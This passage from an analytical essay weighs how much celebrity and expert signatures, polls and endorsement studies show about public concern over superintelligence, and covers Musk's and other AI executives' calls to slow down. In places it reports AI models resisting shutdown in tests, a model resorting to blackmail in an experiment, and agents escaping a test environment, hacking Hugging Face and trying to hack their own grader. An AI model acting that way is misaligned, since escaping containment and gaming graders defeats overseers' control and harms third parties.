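The signatures of Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's former adviser, can't by themselves show that two very different people looked at superintelligence and both came to fear it, because organisers choose whom to ask and don't usually publish the refusals. Suppose 3% of prominent conservatives worry about superintelligence, and an organiser writes to 300 of them. About nine will sign. The published list would look the same if the organiser had written to only ten and nine had signed. Nine names therefore show that some conservatives are worried, but not how many.

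The lists are not independent of one another either. At least 11 prominent people, not counting the organisers, signed both the 2025 statement and the 2026 declaration. They include Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Stuart Russell, the businessman Richard Branson and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Two nonprofits ran most of the campaigns. The Future of Life Institute ran both of these and the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, while the Center for AI Safety ran the 2023 statement on extinction, and its action fund co-sponsored SB 1047. The public's posts about a statement can also come from one source. *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* is a kit of ready-made messages for people to share, so people who post the same warning may only have copied it.

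Even if Bannon was recruited, his signature is fair evidence that he is sincere. His followers dislike Obama's advisers, so he had little to gain from appearing beside Rice unless he cared about the subject. His signature is weaker evidence that he and Rice believe the same thing about AI, because people on the left and the right were by then angry with technology companies for other reasons, and a common opponent is enough to bring them together. The institute's own announcement of the declaration described "a rising backlash to Silicon Valley overreach".

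Polls are better evidence than joint signatures that the concern crosses party lines, because the voters were not selected for their views. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between two descriptions of how AI should develop. Large majorities in both parties' camps favored strong human control and accountability, though support was higher among Kamala Harris voters (89%) than Trump voters (73%).

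The wording made agreement easy, though, because the favoured description also promised strong privacy rights and protection for children, which few people would vote against. In the other, AI moved fast and markets decided what works. A separate question, on prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, avoided most of this problem, and 69% agreed while 9% disagreed. But voters can agree with a statement about superintelligence without caring much about the issue. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind jobs and relationships.

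### When signers mean different things

The signatories of the 2025 statement disagreed even about what they were asking for. The text calls for a "prohibition", but Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Fry feared a power that people could not understand or control. Gordon-Levitt said technology companies use the word "superintelligence" for systems that imitate humans, "groom our kids" and serve advertisements. A system far less capable than a person could do all of that, so he and Fry may have been objecting to different things.

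The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the statement's vagueness was a serious fault. He argued that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global body with enormous and dangerous power. He thought people were signing because the text let them avoid thinking about this. Tegmark replied that campaigners had been right to oppose child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander also defended statements of this kind, arguing that people can agree on an aim first and then work out a plan. The Center for AI Safety summarised this as a defence of consensus statements "as a tool for motivating" more specific policies.

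Tegmark's comparison is partly fair, because people can object to something without having a draft treaty. But Ball reasonably answered that a government can enforce a law against child labour much more easily. Vague wording is acceptable for showing that many people share a worry, but it becomes misleading when someone later presents the same names as support for a particular plan, since most of the signers never saw one.

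In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, a group of well-known people signed a joint statement called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for rules that suited it. The signatories included Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligence would end humanity, and Steven Pinker, who has dismissed that fear for years. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Beff Jezos as a signatory. This is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster.

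Each of them could sign honestly, because signing did not commit anyone to the view that AI is likely to escape human control. Soares could believe that Anthropic was endangering everyone, and Pinker that it was using an exaggerated fear to sell itself. But the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opened with the claim that experts agree self-improving AI "will rapidly create systems we cannot control". It then presented the signatories as responding to that danger and named Pinker first, so a reader who knew nothing about him would have thought that he believed in the danger, when he is a leading sceptic. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), kept closer to what people had signed, describing the complaint as being about the gap between Anthropic's branding and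 its conduct.

Campaigns tend to weaken their wording as they seek more signatures. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a petition connected with the March declaration, aims for a million. Signatories support a future in which AI serves humanity, and they ask governments and companies to protect dignity, creativity and work. The petition doesn't mention the declaration's prohibition on superintelligence, so signing it doesn't show support for one. The appeal above the petition also claims that companies are explicitly designing some powerful systems to resist being stopped. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but that is a different problem because nobody designed them to do so.

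*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes this objection further. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but accuses some organisations of surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. The campaign page of Team Human, the pledge that online creators launched in autumn 2026, gives the charge some support. Its questions for visitors cover fake content, scams, elections and children first, and human extinction last, which is roughly the order that the Seismic Foundation's results would recommend.

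The campaigners can answer that these harms are real and that many of the people they recruited care about them most. Lindsay Nikole and Jenny Hoyos said openly that they signed because of the environment and misinformation. But existing models can already produce plenty of misinformation, so a slowdown in frontier AI would do little about it. Someone who signs for that reason may be disappointed even if the campaign succeeds.

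### Creators, subscribers and payment

Team Human's pledge calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it". The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign is more specific about its remedy than most celebrity campaigns, and sets out how a slowdown might work. Governments would track the specialised chips that frontier models need, as they now track nuclear material, and an international agency would check that everyone complied.

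The claimed total of more than 300 million subscribers is better evidence of potential reach than of support. The five largest channels account for about 165 million of these. Subscribers don't watch every video, and subscribing to a channel doesn't mean agreeing with the campaign. Some of the biggest channels, such as Preston and Fun Squad, make gaming and family videos that many children watch, so part of the audience can't vote. The campaign also describes its allies imprecisely, citing "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" as opponents of smarter-than-human AI. The list it refers to had eight Nobel laureates when the Future of Life Institute counted them in October 2025.

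Creators have their own stake in AI. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Kurzgesagt and Hank Green posted videos in October 2025 about their worries over generative AI, after OpenAI's video generator Sora topped the app charts. MrBeast, the most popular creator, also expressed concern, and many people replied that he was a hypocrite because he had offered an AI tool for making thumbnails. Creators who worry about competing with cheap AI videos could be more willing to sign a pledge about AI in general, although a slowdown in new models wouldn't remove the generators people already have.

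Other creators receive money directly. ControlAI had another success with paid YouTube content when an episode of Green's SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million views. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects for content on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content during that time was about AI's effects on society. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defended the approach by pointing to a "massive awareness gap" and to how many people now get their information from creators.

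Payment weakens an endorsement as evidence because it makes the endorsement more likely even if the claim is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a creator who looks into AI would make a video about the danger with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. An unpaid video then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which should raise a viewer's estimate of the danger from 10% to 40%. If a sponsor's fee raises those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the viewer's estimate should rise only to about 14%. The effect is real, since Green took ControlAI's money despite his own doubts about extinction.

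For most creators this loss is small, because few of them know enough about AI for their opinion to matter much. The sponsor mainly buys time in front of an audience, and payment doesn't make a good explanation worse. The damage to common knowledge is greater, because a viewer who sees ten creators worrying about AI and doesn't realise that sponsors paid for most of the videos will overestimate how many people are worried. The same standard applies to the political groups that Meta, OpenAI and their allies fund to oppose regulation.

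The competition for views also affects what people hear. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and it went on to get 10 million views. The new title was based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but most viewers probably came away thinking murder was the main finding.

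### What followed the statements and what they caused

The calls to slow AI that followed the October 2025 statement are weak evidence that celebrity signatories such as Prince Harry made a difference. Within a year, employees of AI companies had petitioned the US government for a means of slowing AI, the heads of those companies had endorsed a slower pace, and world leaders had called at the United Nations for restraint in the race to superintelligence. But the employees had seen the technology themselves, and Axios attributed the new momentum to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities", which would have alarmed people whether or not any actors had spoken.

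The signers of the employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They know far more than a film star about what the next models can do, so their names carry more weight on that question. Their petition also involved some recruiting, since Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. *We Must Act Now*, a 2026 warning about the economy, came from more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, and evidently got into the news without celebrities.

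Polls show little sign that the celebrities changed many minds. The institute released the poll showing 64% support for waiting on the same day as the October statement, so most Americans already agreed before they could have heard who had signed. The later figures are 69% in February 2026 and 68% in a September 2026 poll cited by Team Human, which asked about pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, though the questions differ too much for a precise comparison. The celebrities may have done more to let worried people know that they were in the majority, which is what the organisers said they wanted.

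Governments can easily acknowledge such statements without acting on them. In September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement, more than 200 prominent people, including Fry and Harari, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the UN General Assembly. Within days Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI. A year later, leaders at the UN were themselves asking for restraint. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed their calls but wanted practical solutions as well.

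## Whether a famous name changes minds

Neri and Cozman's Twitter data showed that people began to associate AI with extinction at about the time Hawking and Musk spoke, but not that either man's fame persuaded anybody. An experiment can better test whether fame persuades people, because the researcher randomly assigns both the message and the speaker. What the researcher measures also matters. Someone who hears an actor warn about AI might merely learn that people worry about it (awareness), or might also come to think a catastrophe more likely (belief), want governments to deal with it before other problems (priority), or sign a petition (action). Awareness can be widespread without the issue becoming a priority, as with asteroid impacts, which most people have heard of but hardly anyone votes on.

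### What celebrity endorsements do in other fields

Most of the research comes from advertising. A meta-analysis combined 46 experiments from before May 2016, with 10,357 participants in total. Each experiment compared people who saw a celebrity endorse something with people who saw the same thing endorsed by someone who wasn't famous, or by no one. Across all outcomes, the average difference between the groups was 0.04 standard deviations (d = 0.04), too small to distinguish from zero.

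People liked something more when a celebrity endorsed it than when it had no endorser. The effect size (d) was 0.24, which means that the average person in the celebrity group liked it more than about 59% of the group with no endorser did. But on average, celebrities made no difference to what people noticed, remembered or intended to do. They also did worse than a quality seal or an award.

The effects varied a lot around these averages. Celebrities made people like a product more when the celebrity suited the product and when the product was unfamiliar. If warnings work the same way, Hawking in 2014 had two advantages over an actor who signs a statement today. A physicist seems a better match for the subject, and few people then had an opinion about superintelligence. But the comparison may not hold, because believing that a technology might kill everybody is a much bigger step than liking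 a brand of shampoo.

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on vaccination in Indonesia that is closer to the case of a public warning. The researchers recruited 37 celebrities and 9 organisations with over 11 million Twitter followers between them. In 2015 and 2016, the participants let the researchers post from their accounts, using messages drawn at random from 550 that the health ministry had approved.

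The researchers wanted to separate the effect of a celebrity's name from that of a celebrity's reach, since a message from someone with a million followers will travel further even if nobody cares who wrote it. They could do this because when a user shared a message on Twitter, that user's followers saw who had written it and who had just shared it, but nobody in between. When a celebrity wrote a message and a fan shared it, the fan's followers saw the celebrity's name. When a celebrity shared an ordinary user's message and a fan shared it again, the fan's followers couldn't tell that a celebrity had been involved.

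People who could see the celebrity's name liked or shared the message 72% more often. The celebrities' own followers, who knew the celebrity was involved either way, responded about three times as often to messages the celebrity had written as to messages the celebrity had passed on from someone else. Citing a medical source made people about 27% less likely to share the message. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share things partly to show that they can recognise good information, and that citing a source removes the chance to do so. Celebrities who cite researchers in their warnings about AI may therefore find that fewer people share them.

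The researchers also chose at random which celebrities would post before a phone survey of some of their followers. Seeing 15 more messages over about a month raised the share of people who knew the campaign's hashtag by about a fifth, from a base of 8%. The share who knew that Indonesia made its own vaccines rose from 57.5% to about 60%. This knowledge mattered because of a rumour that imported vaccines contained pig products. The messages had no detectable effect on knowledge of three other topics. People reported more vaccinations among their friends and neighbours, but the researchers found no effect on people's decisions about their own families. Several of these estimates are uncertain, and the survey could have missed a sizeable effect on behaviour.

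Studies of American politics also offer little evidence that celebrities change opinions. The research company Grow Progress tested celebrity endorsements on 4,023 adults shortly before the 2024 presidential election. The endorsements rarely moved voters and tended to backfire when they did, according to Marketing Brew's *Why bother with celebrity endorsements?* (2024). Dolan (2024) reported in *Taylor Swift's political endorsement* that when researchers attached Swift's name to a policy, young people disagreed with it less but hardly agreed with it more. Another team wrote in The Hill that undecided Swift fans became less likely to say they would vote after seeing a picture of her urging them to vote for Democrats.

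When Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and posted a link to the US government's voting website, 405,999 people followed the link, according to New Lines Magazine's *Taylor Swift and the History of the Celebrity Endorsement*. Many of them may already have been registered, and the figure doesn't measure how many went on to vote. But a star can evidently get a lot of people to take one easy step.

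### Before-and-after tests of AI warnings

People raise their estimates of the danger after hearing a warning about AI, at least for a few minutes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also named and ranked three events that might cause extinction. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of them ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time.

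One of the more effective videos was a CNN clip featuring Hawking. When the results appeared on an online forum, one reader attributed the clip's effect to his reputation as a genius. Another doubted this and thought James Barrat, who spoke in the clip, was an excellent speaker. The results don't show who was right, because no group watched the same clip without Hawking.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new articles and videos. By the ranking measure, awareness rose in 52% of people who saw an item from The Economist. The figure was 48% for CNBC, CNN and a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 30% for two Fox News items. Over 80% of participants had some trust in the higher-scoring outlets, compared with roughly 58% for Fox. The group thought this trust explained much of the difference, and that well-known people and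 professors in some items might have helped.

The figures are too rough to support much of this. With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people. Time published two of the items. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, and the other raised it by about 4. Readers presumably trusted Time about equally both times, so either the content of the articles mattered or the difference was partly chance.

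Neither study had a control group that read nothing or read about something else. People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can guess how they are expected to change their answer.

The same problem affects a study of an event at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after about an hour in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction, Kestin raised objections and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

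The median makes this shift look larger than it was. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoints. The median is the middle answer, so it can jump by a whole range when only a few people change theirs. If five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the median is 50% and the mean is 54%. If one person then switches from 50% to 70%, the median rises to 70% but the mean rises only to 58%. At Harvard, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

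The newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people were responding to arguments that were new to them.

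The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate at the start was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Soares also had a stake in the result, since he was measuring the effect of his own talk. The study is evidence that an hour of argument can persuade newcomers, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of fame, because few people outside the field would recognise his name.

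### Which warnings people respond to

Campaigners often choose between warning about extinction and warning about more immediate concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs were the strongest theme, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

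This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Even if all 18 would persuade half the country to phone a politician, one would still rank last. A low rank also doesn't mean that people disbelieve the message. Someone could accept that AI might cause extinction and still find a child's safety a better reason to phone.

Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the style of the messages. Among messages about jobs and children, those that described the risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or to what other people think. A list of famous signatories is a similar appeal, so this is slight evidence against relying on one.

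Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which people turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Each round had separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

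For the August round, the firm replaced the three names with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed warnings about future risks as scaremongering.

The incident may well have made the difference, but the firm also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and openly acknowledged in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. The result therefore doesn't establish that events persuade people and names don't. Engagious didn't report scores or the number of participants. The people named also profit from AI, so their failure with conservatives is a poor guide to how Hawking would have done.

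### Keeping the message fixed and changing the speaker

To measure what a name adds, researchers have to present the same warning from different speakers. None of the tests described so far did that. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a journalist at Wired. But the passages made different arguments, so a more favorable response to Russell's could have been due to his reputation or to what he wrote.

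The experiment that comes closest to testing whether a famous name changes minds concerned AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to read a text about how AI helps the environment, a text about how AI harms it, or no text. Some people read that the message came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

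People who had read nothing gave an average of 8.5. The negative text lowered this by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21 points respectively. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many comparisons one result like that could easily be chance.

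So the content mattered a great deal and the speaker hardly at all. But both versions relied on scientists' authority, because the journalist was reporting their findings. A warning from Prince Harry would be a much harder test of whether the speaker matters.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the same warning of AI catastrophe and varies only whether it comes from a scientist, a technology executive, a celebrity or a politician. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. To avoid lying to participants, researchers would need a short text that people of all these kinds had endorsed. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence comes close, since its signatories included Bengio, Wozniak, Fry, Rice and Bannon.

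One group would read the statement with no name attached. Four more would each read it with the name of a scientist, a technology founder, an entertainer or a political figure. A sixth would read nothing, and comparing it with the first group would show the effect of the statement itself. Each kind of speaker would need several names, because a result for Bannon alone might not apply to other political figures. Participants would then estimate the danger, rank it against other problems and get a chance to sign a real petition. The researchers should ask them again a month later, when many might remember the claim but not the source, as Hovland and Weiss's work suggests.

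The sample would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. Detecting the 0.24 difference from the advertising research would take about 280 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 per group, or nearly 10,000 across the six groups. With groups of 50, the Existential Risk Observatory could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 or more, so comparing its groups is a poor way to find out whether a famous speaker helped.

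### Whom people trust on AI

Polls give some idea of whose warnings might be persuasive, though people don't always know what persuades them. AI scientists start at a disadvantage compared with other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of Americans to rate scientists on 13 items from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

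| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The gap is much larger for trustworthiness than for competence. People mostly accept that AI scientists know their subject but doubt that the results will be good for everyone else. This distrust may apply less to Hinton or Bengio, because someone who hears "AI scientists" may think of the people building the technology. Someone who already suspects that AI science has harmful side effects also has a reason to listen when one of its founders agrees.

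People also trust university researchers more than companies and politicians. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 American adults, found that AI researchers at universities were the most trusted guides on AI safety, followed by international bodies. One in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. The people most receptive to a warning may therefore be among the hardest to reach through any authority, famous or not.

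In a May 2026 Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults, 54% had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public and 36% for Congress, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot.

But people often get their information from someone other than the person they trust most. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the leading sources of information on AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. A YouTube presenter who interviews a professor could give people both a familiar face and a trusted source, but the Indonesian result suggests viewers might be less inclined to share the video.

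Trust in AI scientists depends much less on politics than trust in climate scientists does. Across all 13 items, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A celebrity whom one party dislikes could conceivably polarise the issue by making AI safety look like the other party's cause.

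### Awareness, belief, priority and action

Famous speakers' best record is in raising awareness. The Indonesian celebrities got more people to pass on a message and probably to recognise a slogan. Hawking and Musk very likely did something similar for AI, but nobody has shown how much. Between the Existential Risk Observatory's two studies, the share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any article rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The group attributed the rise to coverage of ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, though the second study, unlike the first, also had no Dutch participants. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's widely reported statement in 2023.

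The experiments show that warnings can raise people's estimates of AI risk, but they don't show that a famous speaker raises them further. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's project with 1,200 Americans, in which fear and the credibility of the message were the main influences on how seriously people took the risk. A respected name might make a message more credible, but a clear argument might do so too.

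Getting people to prioritise AI risk over other problems is harder than getting them to agree that it matters. At Harvard, 93% of the matched participants agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. But they could agree to put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without making any other problem a lower priority. In 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents rated AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. No experiment has shown that a celebrity can change that ranking.

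Some critics feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Huber reported that those who read headlines about existential risk remained concerned about present harms.

Researchers have the least evidence on whether celebrity warnings about AI lead people to act. Swift's link shows what a star can do with a simple request, but no comparable figure exists for a warning about AI. Support for regulation also may not depend much on accepting the warning. In the Oxford project, telling people that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more than frightening them. Participants in Engagious' first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A celebrity who wants a law passed might therefore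 do better to explain how it would work than to convince the audience that AI could kill them.

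## Billionaires who warn of AI catastrophe while building AI

Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who all run AI companies, did not convince the conservatives in Engagious' dial tests. Some listeners conclude that such warnings are insincere, reasoning that nobody would sell a product he thought might kill everyone. Others think the danger must be real if even the people building AI admit it. Musk is a good case for testing both reactions because he has warned about AI and paid people to build it for over a decade.

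### Musk as investor, founder and competitor

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, a London laboratory that set out to build general AI. He said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money. Google bought DeepMind in January of that year, nine months before he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in a talk at MIT.

After that, Musk worried about Google because, by his account, its co-founder Larry Page cared too little about whether AI would be safe for people. In May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought somebody other than Google should do it first. That December the two men and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Musk gave it about $40 million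 over the next few years.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's work on AI might create a conflict of interest, but emails that came out later suggest a struggle over control. By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and Musk wanted to control the for-profit company they were planning. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that Musk was afraid Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would use advanced AI to make himself a dictator, so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could do the same.

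Musk started his own company, xAI, in March 2023. He merged it with his social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its best-known letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories were supposed to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, but no leading company paused.

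Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, less than two weeks before the letter appeared, but he didn't announce it until July. People who saw his name on the letter therefore couldn't have known that he was about to compete with the companies he was asking to stop. A six-month pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would have restricted OpenAI immediately, while a company with no model could have spent that time hiring researchers and buying chips.

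Musk did not necessarily sign the letter to catch up. He had been warning about AI for nearly nine years by then, and he later said he had expected the letter to be futile and only wanted to put his view on record. But if he thought nobody would pause, he also didn't expect to give anything up by signing. His signature is good evidence that he thought a pause would be wise, but not that he would have slowed his own company down.

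Musk's support for SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, is better evidence that his warnings are sincere. In August 2024 he wrote that it was a tough call, but that the state should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, which Musk was suing, opposed it, so he may have enjoyed taking the other side. But by then xAI was training large models of its own, and the bill would probably have covered them too.

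### Whether it is better to take part

When Musk launched xAI, he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but since that didn't seem realistic, he would try to build it well. Two years later he said he had held back from AI for a while, then realised it would happen with or without him and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

This could be a good reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if he stays out. If he joins, he has a one-in-five chance of building the system that matters most, and he is careful enough to halve the danger if he does. The overall chance then falls to

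0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%.

But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that haste raises the risk by more than two percentage points no matter who wins, he would do better to stay out.

The argument also relies on his being more careful than his rivals, which every founder is inclined to believe. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start their own company in 2021. Musk then founded xAI because he no longer trusted OpenAI. All of them could give much the same reason, but they can't all be the most careful. Google once had a commanding lead, and now four American companies compete at the frontier.

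It is hard to know how fast Google would have moved without a challenger, but it rushed out a chatbot within months of ChatGPT's success, which suggests that new entrants speed up their competitors. Musk's own company, xAI, has also moved quickly. In 2024 it got a data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, with 100,000 of Nvidia's specialised chips, and Musk was proud of the speed.

When Musk endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, people paid attention partly because he controlled one of the companies that would have to slow down. Harris or Harari could only ask others to slow down. But Musk's position in the industry is a benefit only if he uses it to slow the race by more than he has already sped it up.

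### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court that August. He claimed they had taken his money for a charity, then turned the charity into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he ran it, and was now trying to hold back a competitor.

At the trial in 2026, Musk testified about the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked on the irony that a man so worried about this was building an AI company. Her observation about Musk was fair, but it doesn't count against his claim about AI, since a person can be right about the dangers of something he does himself, as a smoker can be about smoking.

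The court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises, or on the risk of extinction. The case did make many private emails public. They show that OpenAI's founders discussed the dangers of AI among themselves as early as 2015, when they had no product to advertise and no reason to expect outsiders to read the emails. This makes it hard to argue that they invented the fear for the public, although they also used it in private to argue about who should be in charge.

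### The slowdown call of 12 September 2026

The heads of several AI companies had been saying for months that they would like to slow down if everyone else did. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, they said at Davos in January that a slowdown would probably be better for everybody. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that AI company employees sent to Washington in July, asked for the tools to slow down because competition made it hard for any one company or country to do so alone. The petition did not yet call for a slowdown.

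The attack on Hugging Face in the same month involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some of its training by early September after similar incidents. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later.

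Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. AI had become good enough at building the next generation of AI that progress might outrun anyone's ability to control it. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents had also pursued targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, though he feared worse from later systems.

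His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need help from governments because some forms of coordination might be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

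Amodei wasn't proposing to halt training, and he expected progress would still seem fast. He also accepted that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

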